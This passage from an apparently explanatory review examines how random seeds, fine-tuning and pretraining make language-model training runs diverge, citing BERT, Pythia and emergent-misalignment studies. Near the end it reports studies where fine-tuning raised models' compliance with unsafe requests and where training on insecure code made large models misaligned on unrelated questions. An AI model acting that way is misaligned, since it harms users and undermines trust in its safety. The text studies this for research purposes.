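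Qin and colleagues found that agreement between runs also depended on the number of distinct grammatical structures in the repeated statements. With fewer than 5, models memorised the structures they had seen and were stable. With 5 to 20, training was unstable and runs differed. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on a general rule. Larger datasets normally contain more variety, so adding data could plausibly make runs less alike at first and then more alike. But Qin and colleagues used only one model size for each task (six layers for questions and four for a similar task about verb tenses), so they didn't test the effect of model size.

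Zhao and colleagues made that comparison with three-layer and six-layer models. When 90% of the repeated statements favoured the correct rule, the three-layer models clustered at around 70% on the separating questions. The researchers conclude that these models were too small to apply either rule consistently. The six-layer models did apply a rule consistently, but a minority applied the wrong one, so the larger models differed more from one another than the smaller ones did. Nobody has shown whether this minority would disappear in still larger models, as the failing runs did in counting. The same question is open for the parentheses experiment described earlier, in which some models counted and others checked the nesting.

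### Circuits that appear on schedule

Induction heads, the copying circuits described earlier, form abruptly but seem to do so at nearly the same point in training whatever the seed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on a billion tokens of web text and recorded when the heads first appeared. They repeated six settings with three seeds each, apparently all with a two-layer model of 50 million parameters. The table converts their figures from logarithms.

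| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Step at which induction heads appear | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 8% |

Changing the batch size and sequence length moved the step at which these heads formed by a factor of 25, while changing the seed moved it by a few per cent. Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread well for any one row, but if the true spread is the same in all six rows, pooling them gives a spread of about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 17%. The smallest spreads are probably finer than the experiment could resolve, because the team saved models only every 10 million tokens in the range where most of these heads formed, and estimated the exact step by fitting a line through the checkpoints.

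Model size had no detectable effect on when the heads formed. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, with one run for most settings. Based on their interval for the effect of size, a model ten times larger could form the heads anywhere from about a quarter earlier to a third later. They left open whether models that form the heads early end up different from models that form them late.

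The evidence on size is better for a simpler component, the attention head that looks back at the previous token. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked it across nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. It emerged at around 1,000 steps in all of them, somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. The layer it appeared in varied considerably more between seeds than the timing did. In terms of the previous argument, p is close to 1 for these heads at every size tested. Copying and looking back one token help on almost any text, so training strongly favours learning them in every run, and chance affects only when and where they appear.

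Timing can be much less repeatable when the effect is small. A warm-up on artificial brackets helped the 3-billion-parameter models described earlier. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tried similar warm-ups in six languages and measured how much sooner the warmed-up model reached the ordinary model's final loss. They used three seeds at each of three sizes (154, 308 and 481 million parameters, excluding the vocabulary table). At the smallest size, they compared 48 combinations of language, warm-up and method of splitting text into tokens. All three seeds showed a gain in 20 combinations and a loss in 6, while the seeds disagreed in the other 22. Chance alone would produce about 6 shared gains, 6 shared losses and 36 disagreements, so the warm-up does seem to help in some settings. Results also varied widely at the larger sizes. A likely reason is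 that the loss curve is nearly flat late in training, so a tiny difference in loss between seeds becomes a large difference in the number of tokens needed to reach the target loss.

### Do separate runs learn the same features?

The internal workings of separate runs overlap only partly, and how much depends on what researchers compare. The strictest comparison is between single neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five existing runs of each of two sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. For each neuron in one run, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the other run's neurons, and called a neuron universal if more than 0.5 remained.

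By that standard, 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), 1.23% in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large, and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is close to GPT-2 small in size. Differences between the model families evidently matter at least as much as size. The percentages also depend on the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied five runs of GPT-2 small partway through training and found 11.33% at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6.

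Nandan and colleagues also found that the share of universal neurons grew with training, from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. Switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others hardly changed them. If that holds up, separate runs share the part of the network that matters most. This is surprising because the other neurons make up about 95% of the total, and it needs replication. The study covers only one model size.

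Attention heads match much better across runs, though less well in deeper models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained some 1,200 models with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters, mostly with 50 seeds per design. They compared heads by which tokens each one attended to, on a scale where 1 means identical. In an eight-layer model, the average first-layer head matched almost perfectly across runs, while the average in the fifth layer was about 0.70. This dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models, and in later layers the heads that differed most between runs were also among the more influential. Longer prompts made the matches worse. These results do not conflict with the theory that widening models should make runs more alike, because they concern depth. A form of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made heads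 considerably more repeatable.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, was more stable than the heads. Neuron-by-neuron comparisons may still understate how much of it runs share. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, with evidence from toy models and Pythia-70M, that separate runs learn the same features up to a rotation. For example, one run might store two unrelated facts, x and y, in two separate units, while another stores (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Both runs hold the same information, but no unit in one has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other. If a random rotation mixes 768 units, the best correlation for a typical unit is only about 0.12. If the paper's claim holds for larger models, a safety team could take a detector that reads one run's internal activity and use it on another run after estimating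 the rotation between them. Tools that depend on particular weights would not carry over so easily.

Training runs can develop similar large-scale structure and still differ in some details. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the components of a small language model respond to different kinds of token, using four seeds. The overall shape of the map was very similar in all four runs, and the boundaries between stages of training moved only slightly. However, one feature, related to spacing in text, went through a distinct stage in only two of the runs, for unknown reasons.

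## Why do fine-tuned copies of the same model generalize differently?

Fine-tuned copies of one base model generalize differently mainly because several rules fit the fine-tuning data about equally well, and small chance differences decide which rule each copy learns. Early experiments also included many runs that never learned the task. Better optimizer settings prevent most of those failures, but there is little evidence that they make the successful runs learn the same rule.

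### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) made the problem well known with *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a collection of about 390,000 sentence pairs. The task is to classify whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of the small new output layer that turns BERT's internal values into one of the three answers.

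On new MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, so their error consistency was at least 0.74, where 0 would mean their errors were unrelated. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526.

The team then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The table shows percentage accuracy on pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50%.

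| Type of pair | Example of a false implication | Lowest | Highest | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Extra phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
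| Two nouns joined by "and" | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All five types | | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |

Where the shortcut gives the right answer, the copies scored 93% to 98%. On passives they agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong.

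The wide ranges come partly from how such test sets are made. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie et al., 2020) points out that templates produce many nearly identical sentences, so a model's answers to them tend to be right or wrong together. If a copy had an independent 19% chance of getting each of 1,000 swapped pairs right, its score would have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. A standard deviation of 17 points requires a correlation of only about 0.19 between any two answers. HANS therefore magnifies a moderate but real difference between copies.

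### Initial weights or data order?

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the effects of initial weights and data order. They fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters, on four tasks. The initial weights they varied were those of the new output layer, which had 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the total. They combined 25 sets of initial weights with 25 data orders on each of the three smaller tasks, and 15 with 15 on the largest, for 2,100 runs in all. The spreads below are standard deviations, on a scale where a perfect score is 100.

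| Task | Training examples | Both varied | Only one varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 to 5.9 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 to 6.7 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 to 9.5 |
| SST (is a film review positive?) | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.28 |

Fixing only the initial weights or only the data order barely reduces the variance. On MRPC, roughly five sixths of the variance comes from the particular combination of the two, and neither has much effect on its own. The repeated-text pretraining runs of Kim and colleagues, described earlier, showed much the same pattern.

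Dodge and colleagues also concluded that some seeds are better than others, based on comparing the best and worst seed on each task. Their test overstates the evidence because the best and worst of 25 seeds will differ by luck. Even if seeds made no difference, the comparison would typically give a p-value of about 0.005. Five of their eight p-values are about that size or larger. The other three are much smaller, so there is probably some effect, most clearly for initial weights on MRPC and RTE and for data order on SST. One set of initial weights also ranked among the top three on all four tasks, which would happen by chance in only about one in 200 such experiments.

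### What makes the runs diverge

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many minima that are equally attractive to the network, so small random differences decide which one a run reaches. This is an example of underspecification, in which the training data do not determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues described the same problem in image networks. MNLI is a large dataset, but few of its sentences contradict the shortcut of relying on shared words, so a copy that uses the shortcut loses little accuracy. McCoy and colleagues proposed using either models with stronger built-in preferences or training sets that cover more kinds of sentence.

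Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also be unstable because the model gets few updates. Three passes through the 2,500 examples of RTE, in batches of 16, amount to about 470 updates. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, cut three datasets down to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds. After the usual three passes, many more runs failed than with the full data. When they trained for as many updates as the full dataset would have provided, the spread between seeds returned almost to its original level and only one run failed, although average accuracy was lower. Most of the instability that earlier researchers had blamed on the amount of data therefore came from the small number of updates.

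Fine-tuned copies of a model can diverge because the layers near the output start from poor weights. The new output layer is random, so its first errors send arbitrary corrections back into the pretrained weights. But randomness itself may not be the main problem. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) replaced the weights in up to six of BERT's top layers with random ones, and the runs usually became more alike. On 1,000 MNLI examples, average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 66.4% and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.2 points to 0.6. The researchers argue that the top layers are too specialised for the pretraining task to be a good starting point.

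**A missing step in the optimizer.** BERT's original code used a version of the optimizer Adam without its bias correction. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and without the correction each update t is too large by the factor

(1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t).

The factor is 3.2 at the first update, 6.5 at the tenth, 3.2 at the hundredth and still 1.6 at the 470th. The usual gradual increase in the learning rate offsets only part of it. On a large dataset such as MNLI, most training happens after the factor has settled at 1.

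Oversized early updates can stop a run from learning. In the failed runs that Mosbach and colleagues examined, the gradients in the lower layers shrank almost to zero and the training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving two answers equal probability. Zhang and colleagues found that 48% of their uncorrected runs on RTE scored below 55%, close to chance.

These failures affect the larger BERT most. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gives results for 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each size on MRPC. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After removing the chance variation from a limited test set, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08, so the larger model had about 100 times as much variance. Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in the smaller model. The comparison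 is weak evidence about the effect of size itself, because a training recipe that barely works at one size can fail outright at another, as the diverging chemistry models also suggest.

### What the remedies fixed

Mosbach and colleagues recommended bias correction, a small learning rate and 20 passes through the data instead of three. The table shows average scores over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

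| Task | Original recipe | Corrected recipe |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The standard deviation alone would understate the improvement on RTE, where always giving the more common answer scores 53%, because most runs under the original recipe failed with similar scores.

Runs with almost no training loss still differed in accuracy on held-out questions, which Mosbach and colleagues attribute to differences in how the runs generalize. On RTE, most of this variation may be chance, because there are only 278 held-out questions, and independent luck on each one could produce a spread of up to 2.8 points.

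These results don't show that the remedies narrowed the spread on unfamiliar sentences. Mosbach and colleagues measured stability, and Zhang and colleagues reported scores, on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. For differences on individual examples, Mosbach and colleagues referred readers to McCoy and colleagues. There is also good reason to doubt that bias correction would have helped. All 100 copies in the HANS experiment had learned MNLI well, so there were no failed runs to fix, and when Zhang and colleagues applied bias correction to the whole of MNLI, it neither improved nor worsened performance.

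### Groups with different strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 copies and asked what lies between them. They mixed the weights of two copies A and B in every proportion,

θ(α) = α × θ_A + (1 − α) × θ_B,

and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI pairs. If the loss rises above the straight line between the two copies' own losses, there is a barrier between them. The team took the highest barrier on any stretch of the path as a distance, and sorted the copies into groups by it.

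The copies fell into two groups, one of 88 and one of 12. Mixtures of copies from the same group mostly kept a low loss, while mixtures of copies from different groups had a higher loss. The smaller group behaved as if sentences were unordered collections of words. The larger group used some sentence structure, but this led to a different shortcut, which was to treat any complete clause inside a true sentence as true.

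| Group | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS pairs that defeat the word-overlap shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 88 copies | 84.4% (0.2) | 30.1% (11.0) |
| 12 copies | 83.9% (0.2) | 9.6% (3.3) |

The groups explain less of the variation between copies than they first appear to. From the table, the gap between them accounts for about 29% of the variance on these HANS pairs. Most of the rest is among the 88 copies that share a group, and even their average accuracy is well below chance. In duplicate-question detection, the groups differed by only 1.2 points on the test designed to separate them. In grammaticality judgment, only one of 48 copies stood apart from the others.

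Longer training did not merge the groups. Juneja and colleagues followed the duplicate-question models through fine-tuning and found that copies near the border drifted into the larger group, while those well inside either group moved further in. Extra updates can therefore help a run that has not yet learned the task without changing a strategy that has already settled.

Training only the new output layer before fine-tuning the full model reduced the barriers. This first step has a single best solution, so every run starts full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. The distinct groups largely disappeared, but accuracy on the HANS pairs changed only slightly, so the models evidently still used the shortcut.

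### The base model's own seed

McCoy and colleagues guessed that their copies would have varied even more if each had come from a separately pretrained BERT. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) found that two fine-tuned models agreed on 88.3% of the hard HANS items if they shared a base model and on 81.9% if they did not. The guess was right, but changing only the fine-tuning seed produced about two thirds as much disagreement as changing both the seed and the base model.

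In some settings the base model matters far more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. The text identified each city only by a code, so the models had to infer the map from these statements. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task about angles between cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from outside them, while the test questions mixed the two.

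The pretraining losses were all within a 5% range, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. The median model scored 89% on the familiar kind of question. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that generalized best, about as many as expected by chance.

Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the base models with 14 data orders each. Good and bad models stayed that way across data orders, and only models near the border depended much on the fine-tuning seed. The all-or-nothing abilities described earlier show the same pattern.

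The cause seems to be the internal representations that a model forms during pretraining. Making the internal activity of a model that generalizes poorly more like that of one that generalizes well, and keeping it that way during fine-tuning, raised accuracy on mixed questions to 28% in one case and 27% in another. Training the poor models to imitate the good one's outputs left them at about 7%. Two base models can therefore produce almost the same outputs and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

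### An inference about large models

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Robert Kirk generalized from results like those of Juneja and colleagues. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often have barriers between them, whereas copies of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but much longer pretraining, do not fall into clear groups. Kirk proposed that a base model trained close to convergence has one set of features that is clearly the most useful, so every fine-tuning run adopts it. A less thoroughly trained base model has several candidate sets, and which one a run adopts depends on chance. Since developers usually trained large language models on their text only once, he thought these models are far from convergence and their fine-tuning is likely to be path-dependent.

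This is a reasonable guess, which Kirk presents as a guess and says took about two hours to write, but the evidence is too weak to support the argument. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its objective and settings. Although copies of RoBERTa did not form groups, Juneja and colleagues found barriers between them about as high as those between copies of BERT. Kirk also cites work on another model, T5, but notes that each of those experiments compared a single pair of fine-tuned models.

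Seeds still matter for some newer models. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Llama-2 fine-tuned on data with 40% of the labels wrong was unharmed with one seed, lost 11% with another and collapsed with a third. In one case from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Neither study tested whether longer pretraining would have helped. Kirk suggests more cautiously, in a comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, that path dependence is probably a property of particular training processes, high in some and low in others, and this seems the safer view.

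### Why pretraining looks steadier

Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same procedure, but differences in their conditions can explain why one gives more consistent results than the other. The table compares the largest Pythia models from the repeated pretraining runs with two of the fine-tuning experiments, using rounded figures.

| | Pythia, pretraining | Larger BERT on RTE | Smaller BERT on MNLI |
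|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 410 million | 340 million | 110 million |
| Training targets | 300 billion tokens | 2,500 labels | 390,000 labels |
| Targets per parameter | 730 | 0.000007 | 0.004 |
| Updates | 143,000 | 470 | 37,000 |
| Result across seeds | Similar scores, apart from two bad runs in ten | Standard deviation of 6.9 points, with many failed runs | Within 1.2 points on MNLI, but 5% to 55% on HANS |

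The small amount of data per parameter and the small number of updates explain much of the spread between runs on RTE. RTE has too few labels to determine most of the weights, even in principle, and training ends before the optimizer settles. The ratio of data to parameters overstates the problem, since the pretrained weights already hold most of what the task needs. Still, the spread on SST, which has 67,000 examples, was less than a twentieth as large with the same 340 million parameters.

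MNLI, by contrast, provides tens of thousands of updates, and the copies do agree on new pairs of the same kind, but it lacks evidence against the shortcut. The smaller group of copies, which ignored sentence structure altogether, lost about half a point on MNLI and about 20 points on the HANS pairs as a result, so the training loss barely distinguished the two strategies. Ten times as many pairs with the same mixture of sentences would probably leave the training penalty for the shortcut about the same, but a modest number of pairs that contradict the shortcut would raise it.

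Pretraining on ordinary text penalizes many more shortcuts than fine-tuning does, because a model that ignored word order would predict the next word badly almost everywhere. But pretraining runs also differ where the text offers little evidence. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs differed much more on rare words than on common ones. Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on ambiguous questions, and the models split between two grammatical rules.

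## Does a larger or longer-trained base model make later training steadier?

Neither a larger base model nor longer pretraining reliably makes later training steadier. Fine-tuning results still vary with the random seed in models with tens of billions of parameters, and in some experiments longer pretraining left fine-tuned copies further apart. For several behaviours, repeating the pretraining changes the result more than repeating the fine-tuning does. Experiments that start every run from one base model therefore capture only part of the variation.

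### Safety scores at one and seven billion parameters

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the new data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tested how much this damage depends on the seed. Two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, were each fine-tuned on two general-purpose sets of 14,624 instructions, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the model's own weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each fine-tuned copy's harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that it fulfilled.

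Fine-tuning raised the score substantially for both models on both datasets. The largest gap between seeds, the one between 0.73 and 0.82 mentioned in the previous section, came from the 1-billion-parameter model after four passes through one dataset.

That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because it reflects random sampling of the models' answers as well as the seed. If the outcome of each of the 440 requests were an independent draw, the scores would have a standard deviation of up to 2.0 percentage points, and the best and worst of five runs would typically be 4.6 points apart. A gap of 9 points would appear in only about one in 80 such comparisons. But the team made 20 comparisons with this sampling setting, so the chance of at least one gap that wide would be about one in five.

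The spread was widest for the smaller model, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model with perhaps 8 billion parameters, also varied widely across five seeds. Its fine-tuned copies were safer on average than the original, probably because OpenAI adds safety measures to its fine-tuning service.

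### Three seeds at 35 billion parameters

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek, including a 35-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion parameters per token. Accuracy hardly changed, so they spent weeks building better training data. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data.

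| Seed | Average score | Score on logic questions | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or recipe. Given a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. One recipe effect, of 6.9 points, held up because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

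If chance affected each of the 1,000 test questions independently, the standard deviation would be less than half this large, so something must have shifted many answers together. The table suggests this happened because the poor run often left out the line that the scoring program reads. In another case, changing the seed cut a model's success on logic questions whose answer was "true" from 85% to 17%, because the model answered "unknown" instead.

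The language of the reasoning did not depend on the seed, and the length of the reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. Relative to its average, that range is slightly wider than the one for accuracy (14% against 10%). The length looks steady because fine-tuning changed it so much, from about 1,000 words in the base model to about 150. The training data strongly affected the language and length of the reasoning, so both changed in the same way in every run. It had little effect on accuracy, where most of the remaining variation was noise.

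Three runs of one configuration cannot show a trend with model size, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The experiment does show that the seed can still matter at 35 billion parameters.

### Emergent misalignment from 4 to 671 billion parameters

The widest comparison of sizes concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds for each. Another model then rated the fine-tuned models' completions of 240 neutral sentences from 0 to 10 for alignment, meaning good intentions and conduct.

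The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code models scored. The other seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed no significant effect with either seed.

| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Gap between seeds | Gap as share of average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 1.36 | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 17% |
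| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 1.07 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 0.95 | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 99% |

This resembles the all-or-nothing abilities described earlier, which all runs acquire at large sizes but only some acquire, by chance, at intermediate sizes. Here, however, the outcome that recurs across runs at large scale is a bad one. Size doesn't fully explain the effect, which was significant with only one seed in the 671-billion-parameter base model.

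The split into "both seeds" and "one seed" is also partly an artifact of the significance test. An effect of 0.99 in the 70-billion model was not significant, but one of 1.02 in the 235-billion model was. Measured in points, the gap between seeds was widest in one of the two largest models. As a share of the average effect, it was smaller in the two models that showed the effect with both seeds. Two seeds per model are too few to establish either pattern.

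Seed 200 had the stronger effect in all five models. If the seeds' effects were unrelated across models, the same seed would be stronger in all five only one time in 16. A seed may therefore have similar effects on different models, perhaps by putting the training examples in the same order.

Results on whether the effect occurs were much more consistent with stronger training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, which is much closer than code to the harms their test sentences cover, all 12 became misaligned. The correlation between model size and severity of misalignment was 0.90, up from 0.67 for code.

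### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how strongly training amplifies a small disturbance. They trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and then trained both to the end on the same batches in the same order. With no other source of randomness, any difference at the end comes from that change. They measured the difference mainly by the loss barrier between the two networks, as Juneja and colleagues did for copies of BERT.

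In a small image network trained from scratch, changing one of its roughly one million weights at the start of training created a barrier. The same disturbances made after 0.5% of training left much lower barriers, and past the halfway point only a change a tenth as large as the initial weights left any barrier.

A wider network with fewer layers was the most stable variant tested, and a longer learning-rate warm-up also helped. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barriers. The wider network had about as many parameters as the standard one, so this result supports the theory that width makes runs more alike but does not test the effect of adding parameters.

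Pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones, but extra pretraining did not always add to this:

- In image networks pretrained on one set of small photographs and fine-tuned on another, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable.
- In MultiBERT, the set of repeated BERT runs described earlier, the checkpoint after 2 million steps had higher barriers than those after 20,000 and 200,000 steps on two of the five tasks.
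- In OLMo-1B, an open language model, later checkpoints had higher barriers after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The three checkpoints had seen 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens.
- An 86-million-parameter image transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the same design without it. They were also higher than those of two larger transformers, with 304 and 632 million parameters.

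Kwok and colleagues suggest that the longest-trained MultiBERT, at 2 million steps, may have overfitted its pretraining text, which it had processed about 100 times. They cite its lower accuracy before fine-tuning, but at that point the new output layer is untrained and accuracy is close to chance. After fine-tuning, this checkpoint was the most accurate of the three on all five tasks.

These results count against Robert Kirk's guess, described in the previous section, that fine-tuning would be less path-dependent if the base model had been trained close to convergence. They do not refute it, because each figure averages only two runs and two copies with a barrier between them can still give the same answers. In the BERT models, however, higher barriers did go with larger differences in internal activity.

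Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues used the word "ossification" in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) for cases in which pretraining leaves a model less able to adapt to a large amount of new data. Ossification concerns how well a model learns, not how much separately fine-tuned copies of it differ. But a model that changes little during fine-tuning might well produce very similar copies.

### Dividing the variance between pretraining and later training

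Every fine-tuning experiment so far in this section repeated only the later training, from a fixed checkpoint. A nested design can separate the two sources of variation. The experimenter pretrains several base models that differ only in their seed, and then post-trains each of them several times. The score of copy f of base model b is

score(b, f) = overall average + effect of base b + effect of later run f.

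The variance among copies of one base model, averaged over the base models, estimates the variance from later training, V(later). The averages for the different base models also vary, but part of that is leftover luck from later training. With F copies of each base model,

V(base) = variance of the base models' averages − V(later) / F.

Suppose there are five base models with four copies of each, the variance among copies of one base is 4, and the variance of the five averages is 10. Then V(base) is 10 − 4/4 = 9, and the pretraining run accounts for 9/13, or 69%, of the total variance. An experimenter with a single base model would see a standard deviation of 2 points and might call the process steady, but repeating the whole process, including pretraining, would give a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6 points.

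Adding copies does not make up for having few base models. With five base models, even a very large number of copies leaves the estimated standard deviation between base models as uncertain as any standard deviation estimated from five runs.

Yang and Park used this design on their small transformers that learned the positions of cities. With seven base models and 14 fine-tuning runs of each, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the models generalized. In a repeat with 43 base models and 10 runs of each, it accounted for 73.6%. The larger sample is probably the better guide, because the seven were picked to include good, borderline and bad models. Only 15 of all 278 base models were good, so this selection exaggerates the differences between base models.

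Yang and Park also paired the initial weights from each of ten pretraining runs with the data orders from the other runs. A run's original result did not predict how well its weights did with other data orders or how well its data order did with other weights, so neither the weights nor the order alone made a seed good.

They repeated part of the work on Pythia, using the ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes. They fine-tuned the models on separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested whether the models could combine two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten seeds at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. Accuracy varied more between seeds in the larger model, but *PolyPythias* found that two of the ten runs at that size had failed, which may explain some of the difference.

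The cause again seems to lie inside the base model. When Yang and Park trained the weakest 160-million-parameter model so that a deep layer resembled the one in a strong model, its accuracy rose from 22% to 40%. When they instead kept the layer close to its original state, accuracy reached only 26%.

Research on emergent misalignment also provides evidence that the base model largely determines the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to use a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly it would do on them afterward. They also tried several learning schedules and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar training loss.

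### When the base models differ by design

Pretraining seems to shape a model's cognitive biases more than the instruction data used later. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds. They scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases known from human psychology. To test anchoring, for instance, they compared the budget a model chose with the one it chose after a question that mentioned an irrelevant figure.

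The models clustered more by base model than by instruction data. A measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.104 for base models, 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Even 0.104 means that the groups overlap heavily. The seed changed the strength of some biases considerably, and on average bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did.

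This comparison shows that the effects of a developer's pretraining choices can persist through later training. It does not measure the effect of the pretraining seed, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and training text.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that even a small choice in earlier training can change how a model responds to later training. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B that had seen about 49 billion tokens. Each copy trained on 500 million more tokens from a single kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or passages that describe harmful requests and criticise unsafe replies. Every copy then received the same instruction training, which also taught it to refuse harmful requests, followed by the same direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

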